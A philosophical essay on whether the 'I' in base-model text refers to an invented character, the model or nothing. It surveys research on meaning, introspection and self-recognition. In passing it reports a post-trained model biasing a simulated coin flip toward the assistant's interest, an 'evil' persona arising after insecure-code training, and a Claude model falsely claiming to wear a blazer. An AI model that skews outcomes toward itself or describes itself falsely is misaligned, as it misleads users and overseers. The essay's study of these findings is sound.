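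- The text has a meaning, but this "I" has no referent. "The present king of France is bald" is a perfectly good English sentence, although France has no king.
- "I" is not a referring word. In "It is raining", the word "it" fills a gap in the grammar, and it would be silly to ask what "it" is. On this claim, "I" is like that for everyone.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the claim that the text has no meaning. Their argument is short:

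1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, along with beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore, the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a bat used in sports. Everyone else can see this and assumes she meant the sports equipment, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about. They make the same point about pronouns. In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably," the word "he" could mean David or another man the speaker has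 in mind. If a model without intentions produced these sentences, there would be no fact about who "he" was.

They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes connect it to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car's trunk in Britain. The speaker doesn't need to think about this consciously, as long as her thought about the car leads her to say "boot".

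Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, and developers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans. When Sita tells a visitor which subway train to take, she is expressing a belief about trains, whereas the model has only statistics about tokens. Sita also chooses between several ways of saying the same thing, while a model's random draws can lead it to give contradictory answers to one question. In the beekeeping interview, an extreme case, a single draw can decide whether Ben keeps bees.

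One of their reasons for the second premise is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" identically whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only when the token enters the network. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that attention then gives each occurrence of a word a representation that depends on its context. Training pushes the representation of "racket" one way when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby. The network therefore distinguishes a word's different meanings, although this doesn't give the model intentions.

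Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they reject the first premise because it fails for people too. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" can slip and say "tennis bat", and has used the word "bat" without intending to. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the message. Stone and Stojnić hold that words are meaningful if they have conventional forms, the right causal history and a suitable place in a discourse.

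These examples show that meaning can depart from what a speaker intends. They don't quite show that meaning can exist without any intentions, since the doctor did intend to write an English sentence to somebody. An example in Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* comes closer. A man can repeat the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "The dog barks". As long as he is sensitive to its grammar, he performs what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, the act of producing words as words of a language. What he says is true or false even though he doesn't understand it. Dust that settles into the same letters contains no words, because grammar had nothing to do with how the letters got there. Green argues that language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so their words keep their ordinary meaning.

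Green also points out that it is easy to confuse what a speaker means with what the words mean. A model that means nothing by its words may still produce words that mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the meaning of words requires intentions too, but their most persuasive examples don't apply to "I". We need to know what Sita had in mind to know which bat she was talking about, whereas in Kaplan's theory nobody's intention determines what "I" refers to.

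Their general argument about languages does apply. A Polish sentence can begin with "I", where it means "and", so something has to make Ben's "I" an English pronoun. The English words around it and the English texts the model was trained on seem enough to do that. If they are, Ben's line has a meaning, and we can ask whether its "I" refers to anything.

### Anscombe's argument

The claim that "I" is not a referring word comes from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's 1975 paper "The First Person", at least as it is usually read. Botterell and Stainton (2018) describe that reading in *An Anscombean Reference for 'I'?* and then reject it.

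On the usual reading, Anscombe supposes that "I" refers and derives an absurdity. A person who says "The man with the hat is smoking" may be looking at a trick of the light, or at a woman with a large hairdo. A person who says "I am smoking" can't fail to refer in either way. This seems true even of someone floating in a tank, cut off from all sensation, who thinks, "I won't let this happen again." So if "I" refers, it must pick out something the thinker can't miss or mistake, even with no awareness of a body. That sounds like Descartes's non-physical self, which Anscombe considered close to nonsense, so she concludes that "I" doesn't refer.

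The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thought this easy to refute. Anscombe could say, "I am Elizabeth Anscombe." Since Elizabeth Anscombe wrote the book *Intention*, it follows that she could also truly say, "I wrote *Intention*." This inference would be hard to explain if "I" referred to nothing, like the "it" in "It is raining".

Botterell and Stainton also compare "I" with the "it" in weather sentences. "I smoke" implies that something smokes, but "It is raining in Florida and snowing in Wisconsin" doesn't imply that something is raining in one state and snowing in the other. They add that if Irma says "I smoke" and Ahmed says "Irma smokes", the two agree.

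They think the objections are so obvious that Anscombe can't have held the view. They read her as rejecting only a demanding notion of reference, common at the time, that required a referring word to carry a description of its object. They find a simpler rule in her paper: an assertion with "I" as its subject is true if and only if its predicate is true of the person making the assertion. Like Kaplan's rule, this requires no intention to refer to anyone in particular.

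The usual reading wouldn't tell us much about base models, because it treats Ben's "I" and a living beekeeper's "I" in the same way and so can't explain why Ben's seems especially doubtful. Anscombe's rule is more helpful because it applies only when somebody makes the assertion. Ben makes it within the interview, but he doesn't exist outside it. Unless the generator or someone else is making the assertion there, the rule has nobody to apply to, and "I" still has a meaning but no referent, like "the present king of France".

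The rule also doesn't tie "I" to whatever makes the sounds. Anscombe imagines a voice explaining that its "I" means someone who has borrowed a human being to speak through, not the human being making the sounds.

### How "Peano" gets its referent

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that at least some words in a model's output refer. The argument is based on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of "Paris". Examining the person who says "John is in Paris" won't reveal which city the name refers to, because that depends on the history of the name's use.

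In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, a friend called Luke texts, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if Luke knows nothing else about him. If ants left a trail in the shape of the same words, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

In the philosopher Saul Kripke's explanation, someone first gives a person a name, and others then pass it from speaker to speaker. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because it is at the end of a chain of uses that leads back to him. A language model's training texts are full of uses from the same chain, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the "Peano" it produces may refer to him too.

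Kripke also requires that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions but replies that they don't need one here. The intention serves to keep later uses of the name in line with earlier ones, and training does this for a model by making it use words as its training texts do.

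*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this part of Koch's argument on the grounds that a model uses texts only as data about sequences of words. Similarly, a researcher could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without taking part in any philosophy. The essay still concludes that ChatGPT's names refer, but it attributes this to the designers' intention that ChatGPT give true answers.

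The appeal to designers works better for a chatbot than for a base model, which nobody trained to give true answers. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a related problem. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

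Green objects to Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as people. A model that only processes text can't point out a red beach ball, for example, as a person can. But Koch's argument probably doesn't need such a strong claim. For "Peano" to refer to Peano, it is enough that the name in the output comes from texts about Peano and hasn't been reassigned to something else, such as an aardvark.

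### Why "I" inherits only a rule

The history of the name "Peano" leads back to one man, but centuries of English speakers have each used "I" for themselves. They passed on a rule that doesn't specify a particular person. So even if a model inherits the whole history of "I", each new use still needs a context that supplies an agent.

The four post-trained models that Oğuz and colleagues tested did better with "I" than with other indexicals, which is some evidence that models learn the rule. But interpreting "I" correctly in someone else's sentence doesn't give the model's own "I" a referent, just as a person can know how to read "I" on an unsigned note without knowing who wrote it.

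Koch claims only that names and what he calls paradigm terms, which include words for kinds of things, refer. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a commentary on Mandelkern and Linzen's paper, think the externalist argument works at most for a narrow class of expressions like these. They ask where a language model is, so that "here" could refer to that place, and whom it could mean by "us" and "them". They think turning to the characters doesn't solve the problem, since neither the model nor its simulacra seem to occupy the kind of space in which "I" or "here" could have a suitable referent.

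This objection is more convincing for "here" than for "I". Unlike "here", which needs a place, "I" needs only an agent, and Anscombe's thinker in the tank can use it without knowing where she is. The objection also doesn't affect uses within the interview, where Ben is in a studio and "here" refers to that studio. Outside the interview, though, Baggio and Murphy are right that inheriting a word doesn't provide a context for it.

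They suggest that generated text can be *about* something without referring to it. A model's summary of physics papers is about electrons because it would be if a person had written it. They offer this account for names and scientific terms but not for indexicals such as "I", and Ben's line shows why. If a person had produced "I have never owned a hive", it would be about hives, but who else it was about would depend on the person. A radio guest would be talking about himself, while a novelist would be writing about an imaginary character.

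Green's account includes pronouns among the words that can refer in a phatic act, so it seems to give "I" more scope to refer. But the reference has to follow from the word's linguistic meaning, which for "I" is the rule. Suppose a tourist practises the Swahili for "I am hungry" by repeating it after a recording. The words keep their meaning, but he hasn't told anyone that he is hungry.

Lederman and Mahowald make the best case that new text can inherit its meaning. They argue that this doesn't depend on training with human feedback, so it should hold for base models. In their first example, a page that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, and the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare even though nobody meant to copy it. In their second, a simple program replaces names in sentences with other names. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born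 in 1564", which is new and false but clearly meaningful. A language model also takes its words from existing texts. They argue that its whole sentences are meaningful because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training texts are intelligible. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

They assume for simplicity that only names refer, so they don't address "I". If we photocopy a page of a beekeeper's diary, the "I" on the copy refers to the beekeeper, because the copy belongs to her diary just as the original does. Ben's "I" comes from the combined influence of millions of uses of "I" by different people writing about themselves, and isn't a copy of any particular one. It hardly matters which earlier uses of "Shakespeare" influenced the model, since nearly all of them refer to the same man, but it matters a great deal for "I", and there is no good reason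 to choose any one use. An exception would be a model that had memorised a real interview and reproduced it word for word, since each "I" would then be a copy and would refer to whoever said it in the interview.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models aren't sensitive to meaning. They argue that if another community's texts looked exactly like ours but every sentence meant something different, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters and produce the same output. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from either community's books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are usually meaningful. Their better point is that a photocopier, unlike a model, preserves what a particular author wrote. This difference matters little for "hive", which all the authors used in much the same way, but it matters a lot for "I", because what "I" refers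 to depends on who is using it.

Form letters also contain indexicals that nobody chose for a particular person. Stone and Stojnić mention a bank's letter in which "you" refers to the customer, though the people who designed the system have never met her. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When the bank's program sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, even though no employee has either man in mind. The bank's customer record determines which Samuel it is, but our interview has no such record for Ben.

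### New names for new people

The labels in a transcript can also be new. Training texts mention many people called Ben, but not this one, so the chain of earlier uses doesn't lead to him. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, played a major part in the Revolution and was later executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

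Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people's intentions could explain such cases, but the model's creators may have had no relevant intentions, and a random process could have generated the prompt. If a reader's interpretation were enough, it would be hard to explain why a sentence blown into the sand by the wind isn't meaningful. They suggest that the problem disappears if the model has its own intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need consciousness or any particular internal machinery, so a model might qualify.

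Even that wouldn't provide a referent for Ben's "I". Robespierre lived, and the picture is there on the screen, so in both cases there is something for the new name to refer to. Ben is invented. If the model has intentions, it can introduce the name "Ben" much as a novelist would, but a novelist's intentions don't bring a beekeeper's guest to life either. (A created figure or a simulated entity could fill the gap, for those who accept that such things exist.)

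### Testing the answer on Ben's turn

Anyone who claims that Ben's "I" has no referent has to explain why readers understand his line and can work out from it that at least one guest has no hives, that this guest isn't Ana, and that the host might reasonably ask why he came.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the line is meaningless, but they explain why readers still find meaning in it. Readers automatically treat the text as if a competent English speaker had produced it, and so give it "ersatz meaning." People can also learn from ersatz meaning. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, the helpful interpretation of "bats" is the animals, and a person who adopts it may learn something true.

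The explanation works less well for misreadings. A reader who takes Ben's line to mean that *Ana* has never owned a hive has plainly made a mistake. But according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, someone who took the chatbot's "bat" to mean sports equipment wouldn't strictly have misunderstood it, because there was nothing to understand. They would only have chosen an interpretation that was less likely to give them knowledge. That standard can't explain the mistake in the interview, since neither interpretation of Ben's line will teach anyone about a real beekeeper. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the reader has broken the rules of the pretence. But the rule here is that "I" goes with the speaker label, and a rule that every competent reader has to follow looks very much like part of the line's meaning.

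If the line has a meaning but its "I" has no referent, we can easily explain the mistake as the reader misapplying the rule for "I". The rule also explains why two of Ben's turns belong together and Ana's don't belong with them, although neither speaker exists. Nobody confuses "Holmes" with "Watson", although neither name has a referent. Readers can collect what they learn about Ben in what philosophers call a mental file, even if there is no such man.

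Inferences don't need "I" to refer to anything either. "I bought my first hive in 1994" implies that somebody bought a hive in 1994. A reader who knows that Ana is invented can see that this follows without concluding that anyone really bought one, because a valid inference guarantees a true conclusion only if its premise is true.

Truth is harder to explain. Some philosophers think that a sentence whose subject refers to nothing is neither true nor false. On that view, neither Ana's line nor Ben's is true or false, though readers would call both true. Others count simple sentences of this kind as false, which makes their negations true. Then Ana's claim to have bought a hive is false and Ben's claim never to have owned one is true, but only because there is no Ben. Readers who say that both lines are true must mean that they are true *in the interview*. So meaning without reference can explain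 how people understand Ben's line, but explaining why they accept it also requires the idea of pretence.

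## Can "I" refer to the model?

Unlike Ben, the generator exists. If "I" refers to it, Ben's line is about something real and is true without any pretence, since no language model has ever owned a hive. But "the model" can mean several things, and anyone who says "I" refers to the model has to specify which one they mean.

### What counts as the model?

Shanahan lists the candidates for what a chatbot's "I" refers to. It could be the trained network in the abstract, meaning its architecture and weights (the numbers set by training). It could be the process running on particular machines, or only the part of that process that serves one user. Or it could be the network together with the state of a single conversation, which the user can resume after a month away.

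Suppose a company runs one base model on 20 machines, and 1,000 people are each using it to generate an interview. Ben's "I" might refer to the single set of weights, any of the 20 machines, or any of the 1,000 conversations, and his sentence would be true of all of them.

Chalmers considers similar options when he asks what a chatbot's user is talking to. *Where is the Mind?* explains that he rejects the abstract network because it need not be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conditions to have one coherent character. He also rejects the individual machine, because one machine may handle many conversations at once and one conversation may use many machines.

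A better candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same party. Chalmers therefore settles on what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversation history as its own context (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

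*Where is the Mind?* prefers the virtual instance. When a service switches models, the new model gets the text but not the keys and values that the old model computed for it, so it must compute its own. This matters because models sometimes plan ahead. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" internally before writing any of the line. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it might have ended the line with "habit".

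Suppose one model generates "I have never" for Ben and another adds "owned a hive," a switch readers wouldn't notice. On Chalmers's account, one thread produced the whole sentence. But if the producer has to be a virtual instance, one instance produced "I have never" and another produced "owned a hive," so it isn't clear that either has said anything about itself.

### One thread, three speakers

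The host, Ana and Ben share one conversation, so Chalmers's thread can't be what distinguishes them. Chalmers also says that the thing we talk to should process the inputs, produce the outputs, last through the conversation and form a single system. The thread behind the beekeeping interview does all of this, but it fits badly with his further requirement of coherent beliefs and desires, or at least "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as though it believed it. The thread behaves like someone who has kept bees since 1994 in Ana's turns, and like someone who has never kept them in Ben's. We could interpret it as an author who wants both guests to be convincing, but then neither guest's "I" would refer to that author.

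Congdon raises a similar problem for chatbots. When a user tells a chatbot to play a villain or act as a Python interpreter, its quasi-beliefs change immediately, even though the thread continues. Such changes are unusual in a chatbot conversation but happen at every speaker label in an interview.

One response is to divide the thread into parts. *Where is the Mind?* considers the view that a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. A persona here is a stable pattern in the network's activations that brings its own values and traits. Examples are the helpful assistant and the "evil" persona that some models adopt after training on insecure code. Dividing the thread by persona probably wouldn't separate Ana from Ben, because both are polite radio guests. The paper also distinguishes personas from roles, which are shallower. A model can play Charles Darwin, for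 example, without having a Darwin persona.

### Ana's hive and Ben's lack of one

The simplest argument that "I" refers to the model relies on the producer rule, under which "I" refers to whatever produced the words. As we saw, this rule gives the wrong answer for typists and interpreters. Conversations between several speakers raise a more specific problem for it.

Suppose the person typed only the host's opening question, so that the model wrote Ana's "I bought my first hive in 1994" as well as Ben's line. Under the producer rule, both sentences are about the same thing, which we can call g:

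- g bought a hive in 1994.
- g has never owned a hive.

Anyone who buys a hive owns it, at least briefly, so these can't both be true. Yet Ana and Ben haven't contradicted each other.

A defender of the producer rule can reply that people often contradict themselves, and "I" still refers to them. On this reply, the generator said something false in Ana's turn, since it didn't exist in 1994. This is consistent, so the contradiction doesn't refute the rule. But the defender can't explain why readers don't object to Ana's hive but would object if Ben later mentioned his forty hives, because under the rule all three remarks are about the generator.

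The defender could instead say that "I" refers to a smaller producer. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each the result of particular weights working on a particular context. If every "I" refers to the computation that produced that token, Ana's line no longer conflicts with Ben's. But Ben's statement about his forty hives doesn't conflict with his statement "I have never owned a hive" either, because separate computations produced his two uses of "I".

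A larger producer, such as the weights, has the opposite problem. If "I" refers to the weights, it refers to the same thing in all 1,000 interviews. What Ben says about himself in this interview would then contradict what he says in any interview where he is a beekeeper.

It is simpler to say that "I" refers to the speaker named by the label than to the computation that produced that speaker's turns. The defender could say that Ben's "I" refers to all the computation that produced the turns labelled "BEN:", and similarly for Ana. This correctly allows Ben to contradict himself without contradicting Ana, but only because we have already used the labels to group the turns. It also leaves out any line that a person typed for Ana, and makes "I invited Ben" a false claim that some computation sent an invitation.

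### What would connect "I" to the generator?

The case that "I" refers to the generator might be stronger if the network represented itself and used "I" for what it represented. People don't need much self-knowledge to refer to themselves. A man with total amnesia who says "I'm cold" is talking about himself, although he has no idea who he is. But nobody else is presented as the speaker in his case, whereas the label on Ben's turn presents Ben as the speaker. We would need a reason to disregard that label, and an obvious one would be that the network represents itself.

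The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues, described earlier, gives some indirect evidence. When post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the human's turn, it favoured the result that suited the assistant, while its base model did not.

Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The post-trained network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters the network writes.

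None of these would make the human's "I" refer to the model. In "I'm flipping the coin now", "I" refers to the human, who is flipping the coin even if the result is biased. Likewise, a novelist who always lets her favourite character win at cards doesn't become the dealer. The test could at most have shown that a base model has preferences that affect what its characters say, and it found no sign of that.

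### Models that mark their own role

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a more direct connection in 25 chat models with public weights. They placed each of 150 short, neutral texts in a conversation as an Assistant message (the role the model normally writes), as a User message, and as a System message, which usually contains a developer's instructions. The text was identical each time, so any difference in how the network represented it came from the role.

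At each layer, they measured the distance D between the network's activations for each pair of versions, then calculated

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

where A, U and S stand for Assistant, User and System. If the User and System versions are 2 units apart and each is 10 units from the Assistant version, R_A is 0.2. A low value means that the Assistant version stands apart from the other two.

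Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other roles. They counted a layer as marking the model's own role if R_A was the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the texts set aside for testing. In 13 of the 25 models, at least one layer beyond the first third of the network met this criterion.

They also asked the models who had written the message. Seven models answered "you" clearly more often for Assistant messages than for the others, and all seven were among the 13 with the mark. If the mark and this recognition were unrelated, all seven would have the mark by chance about 0.4% of the time.

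To test whether the models used the mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of those seven. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. They then replaced an Assistant message's values along those directions with those from the User version of the same text, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. After this edit, the models claimed the message at most 7% of the time.

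The reverse edit made models attribute the user's messages to themselves, strongly in some models and only slightly in others. Under either edit, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

The researchers also had the models play a guessing game in which one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. To play correctly, a model had to work out whether that message was its own. In the models that could play reliably, the edits changed which side the model took, even though nobody had asked it who wrote any of the messages.

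These models do connect "you" in a question with something inside the network, but that something tracks the role a message is assigned to, regardless of who or what produced the message. Li and colleagues supplied the texts themselves, so a model that "recognised" an Assistant message as its own hadn't generated those words. Ana's lines likewise belong to Ana whether a person or the model wrote them.

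Li and colleagues didn't test base models. All 25 models they tested had chat templates, the fixed formats that show whose turn it is. The researchers suspect that the mark develops during training that rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from other text, and say that comparing versions from before and after such training would test this. One Qwen model had the mark while two earlier ones with the same architecture didn't, so architecture alone doesn't produce it.

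The test would be hard even to set up for our interview. A researcher could put the same words under "HOST:", "ANA:" and "BEN:" and find that one version differed from the other two, but would have no reason to call the role in that version the model's own.

### Can a base model recognise its own writing?

A base model might still be able to identify text it has generated. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a small chat model with its base version. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. They counted a comparison as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's text for the same task, so guessing would score 50%.

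| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC stories | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every type except the answers based on Wikipedia, while the base model was at chance on all of them. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model became familiar with its own output during post-training, which the base model did not have. Base models also imitate many different writers, so their texts may have little in common to recognise.

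Even the chat model mostly couldn't distinguish its own writing from that of other AI models once the researchers had trimmed the texts to equal lengths. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a text, and their answers were close to random. Only four or five of them ever named themselves as the author.

A model can also claim to have written a text that it didn't write. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the chat model's activations linked to words like "my" and "I". When they strengthened it at the right layer, they could make the model claim every text in one of their tests, including those written by humans.

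### Can a base model report on itself?

A model could also connect "I" with itself by detecting what is happening in its own network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a running model, then asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The base models tested often reported an injected thought when there was none, and none of them performed better than chance overall.

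*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same difference in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The base version's answers reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one. At one strength of injection, the post-trained version detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. The researchers also compared versions of another model, OLMo, from several stages of training. The ability first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

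This is good evidence that base models don't *report* their internal states accurately, but they might still detect them. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) studied a post-trained Qwen model that almost always denied that an injection had occurred. Its later layers still showed clear signs of detecting one, but these signs faded just before the output. When the researchers gave the model a document explaining how a model could detect an injection, the probability that it would answer "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. They didn't test a base model, so we don't know whether one would show similar hidden signs.

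The question itself is also a problem, because a base model predicts how the character being asked would answer. If the question is "Do you detect an injected thought?", a character in a story about injected thoughts may well say yes. Asking who wrote a text has the same problem. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, even the post-trained models falsely reported detecting injected thoughts when the conversation was between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or when they had to write a scene about an AI.

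In another version, the researchers directed the question to the user instead of the assistant. The post-trained model still detected injections, though less often, and raised no false alarms. So a line like "Yes, I detect one" can accurately describe the network even when it appears in the user's turn. Similarly, a ventriloquist with a cold might make his dummy say, "I'm losing my voice." The audience learns something about the ventriloquist, but the joke works only because "I" refers to the dummy.

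### When the speaker is an AI

The hardest case for the character view is a turn that correctly describes the generator. Suppose the host says that a computer has joined the programme, and after the label "AI:" the model writes, "I am a language model, so I have never owned a hive."

The line would still be true of the model if "I" referred to someone else, just as a dummy's remark can be true of the ventriloquist. We can test what "I" refers to by imagining that someone else wrote the line. If a novelist had written the same turn, "I" would refer to the computer on the programme, not to the novelist. Nothing in the text shows that "I" refers to something different when a language model writes it.

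If the speaker's next sentence is "They switched me on in 1987, in the basement of this studio," the description no longer fits the generator. It would be odd for "I" to refer to the generator in one sentence and "me" to refer to an invented machine in the next. The two sentences fit together if both words refer to the guest labelled "AI:".

A correct description also doesn't show that the generator has examined itself. One of Lindsey's requirements for introspection is that a description depend on what it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because it learned to say so doesn't meet this requirement. In our interview, the line is likely because of the label and the host's introduction. If we change the label to "ANA:", the same generator will say that it keeps bees, although it is still a language model.

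*Where is the Mind?* reports an experiment that illustrates this with a post-trained model, Qwen 3 32B. After a conversation had led the model to speak as a conscious being, the researchers asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" each time. They then edited the stored activations for its earlier turns, without changing the text, and asked again. It now called itself a "language model" in all ten answers, although it had also been a language model when it gave the first ten.

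Recent base models have another source for such lines, because their training texts contain many conversations with chatbots and articles about them. Marks and colleagues say information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that current assistants adopt. A base model from a company other than OpenAI might therefore continue "AI:" with "I am ChatGPT, and OpenAI trained me." This would be an ordinary thing for that character to say, even though it would be false of the generator.

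Even trained assistants describe themselves in ways that aren't true of the network. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Perhaps a base model could learn true facts about itself from its training texts, such as how networks of its kind work. But it could learn these facts without knowing that they are about itself. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, before he realised that he was the one making the mess. He already knew that somebody was making a mess, but only the thought "I am making a mess" made him stop and check his own bag.

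anotherpanacea, in *What "I" Means, Technically*, a blog post, applies this to language models by asking whether anything in the network works as a pointer to itself. The tests on base models have found nothing like that so far, though they have been few and some were on small models.

"I" can still refer to a model if the transcript presents that model as a speaker. Suppose Llama 3 8B, a real base model, writes a turn labelled "LLAMA 3 8B:". By the convention for transcripts, "I" in that turn refers to Llama 3 8B because the label names it. "I" would also refer to Llama 3 8B if a person had written the turn. If Llama wrote a turn labelled "GPT-3:", "I" would refer to GPT-3.

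The label also leaves open which of the things we call the model is speaking. Shanahan gives the example of a chatbot that says, "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve." The improvement would come in later training, so "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation. But if a user accuses the chatbot of saying something in another window, the chatbot can reasonably deny having said it, and then "I" refers only to the party in this conversation. If the host asks Llama whether it was on the programme last week, "yes" may be the right answer if "I" refers to the weights, and "no" if it refers to the thread.

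## What if the speaker is undecided, real or partly written by a human?

Readers can identify Ana and Ben, the invented guests in the beekeeping interview, from their labels and the host's questions. The speaker is harder to identify when a new poster in a forum thread could be almost anyone, when an interview uses a living person's name, or when a person starts a sentence that the model finishes.

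### A new poster called user_83

Suppose a thread about hospital night shifts ends in "user_83:", a username that hasn't appeared before. Suppose also that in threads like this one, a new poster is a nurse 50% of the time, a patient 30% and a physician 20%. The model continues with "I was on shift when". Bayes' rule, again with invented numbers, gives the new odds that user_83 is a nurse, a patient or a physician.

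| Poster | Probability before | Chance of opening with these words | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.76 |
| Patient | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Physician | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0060 | 0.23 |

The products sum to 0.0263, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The speaker is now very unlikely to be the patient, since patients are rarely on shift.

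The total is also the probability that an ideal model would give to these words. Kang and colleagues write the same sum in a general form:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next turn, and z is everything the text leaves out about its author, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. On their account, the distribution of what people write next is a mixture over possible authors. A base model learns to approximate that mixture, so they call base models "persona mixture models". In our example z has only three values, so the integral is a sum of three products. The network can produce matching probabilities without representing three separate posters.

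When the model had written only "I", the odds were still close to 50, 30 and 20, because nurses, patients and physicians all begin posts with that word. If a nurse had written the post, her "I" would have referred to a nurse from the start, even if readers could only learn this from later words. In a generated post, the "I" may not yet have referred to any one of the three.

### An object that nobody picked

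Shanahan and colleagues compare characters in generated text to the object in a game of twenty questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role generates each answer on the spot, in line with its earlier ones, without having picked an object. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the guesser has it generate that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues think that, in the same way, many characters remain possible and each new piece of text rules some out.

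The model's internal state depends only on the tokens it has processed, so it can't have a secret pick stored separately. Shkolnikov (2026) tested this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* by telling two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point, every run of a given model had the same text and therefore the same internal state. Yet when Shkolnikov asked what the choice had been, the answers ranged across all ten options. These differences can't have come from earlier secret choices, because a run that had chosen option 3 would have had a different internal state from one that had chosen option 8.

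The models nearly always followed a choice that was in the text. When the text gave option 8 as the secret choice, they gave it a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov let a model sample a choice and then added it to the text, later answers followed that choice about 99% of the time.

Some chatbots keep hidden notes between turns and could store a secret there, but a base model has only the text. The argument depends only on the sampling loop, so it applies to base models too.

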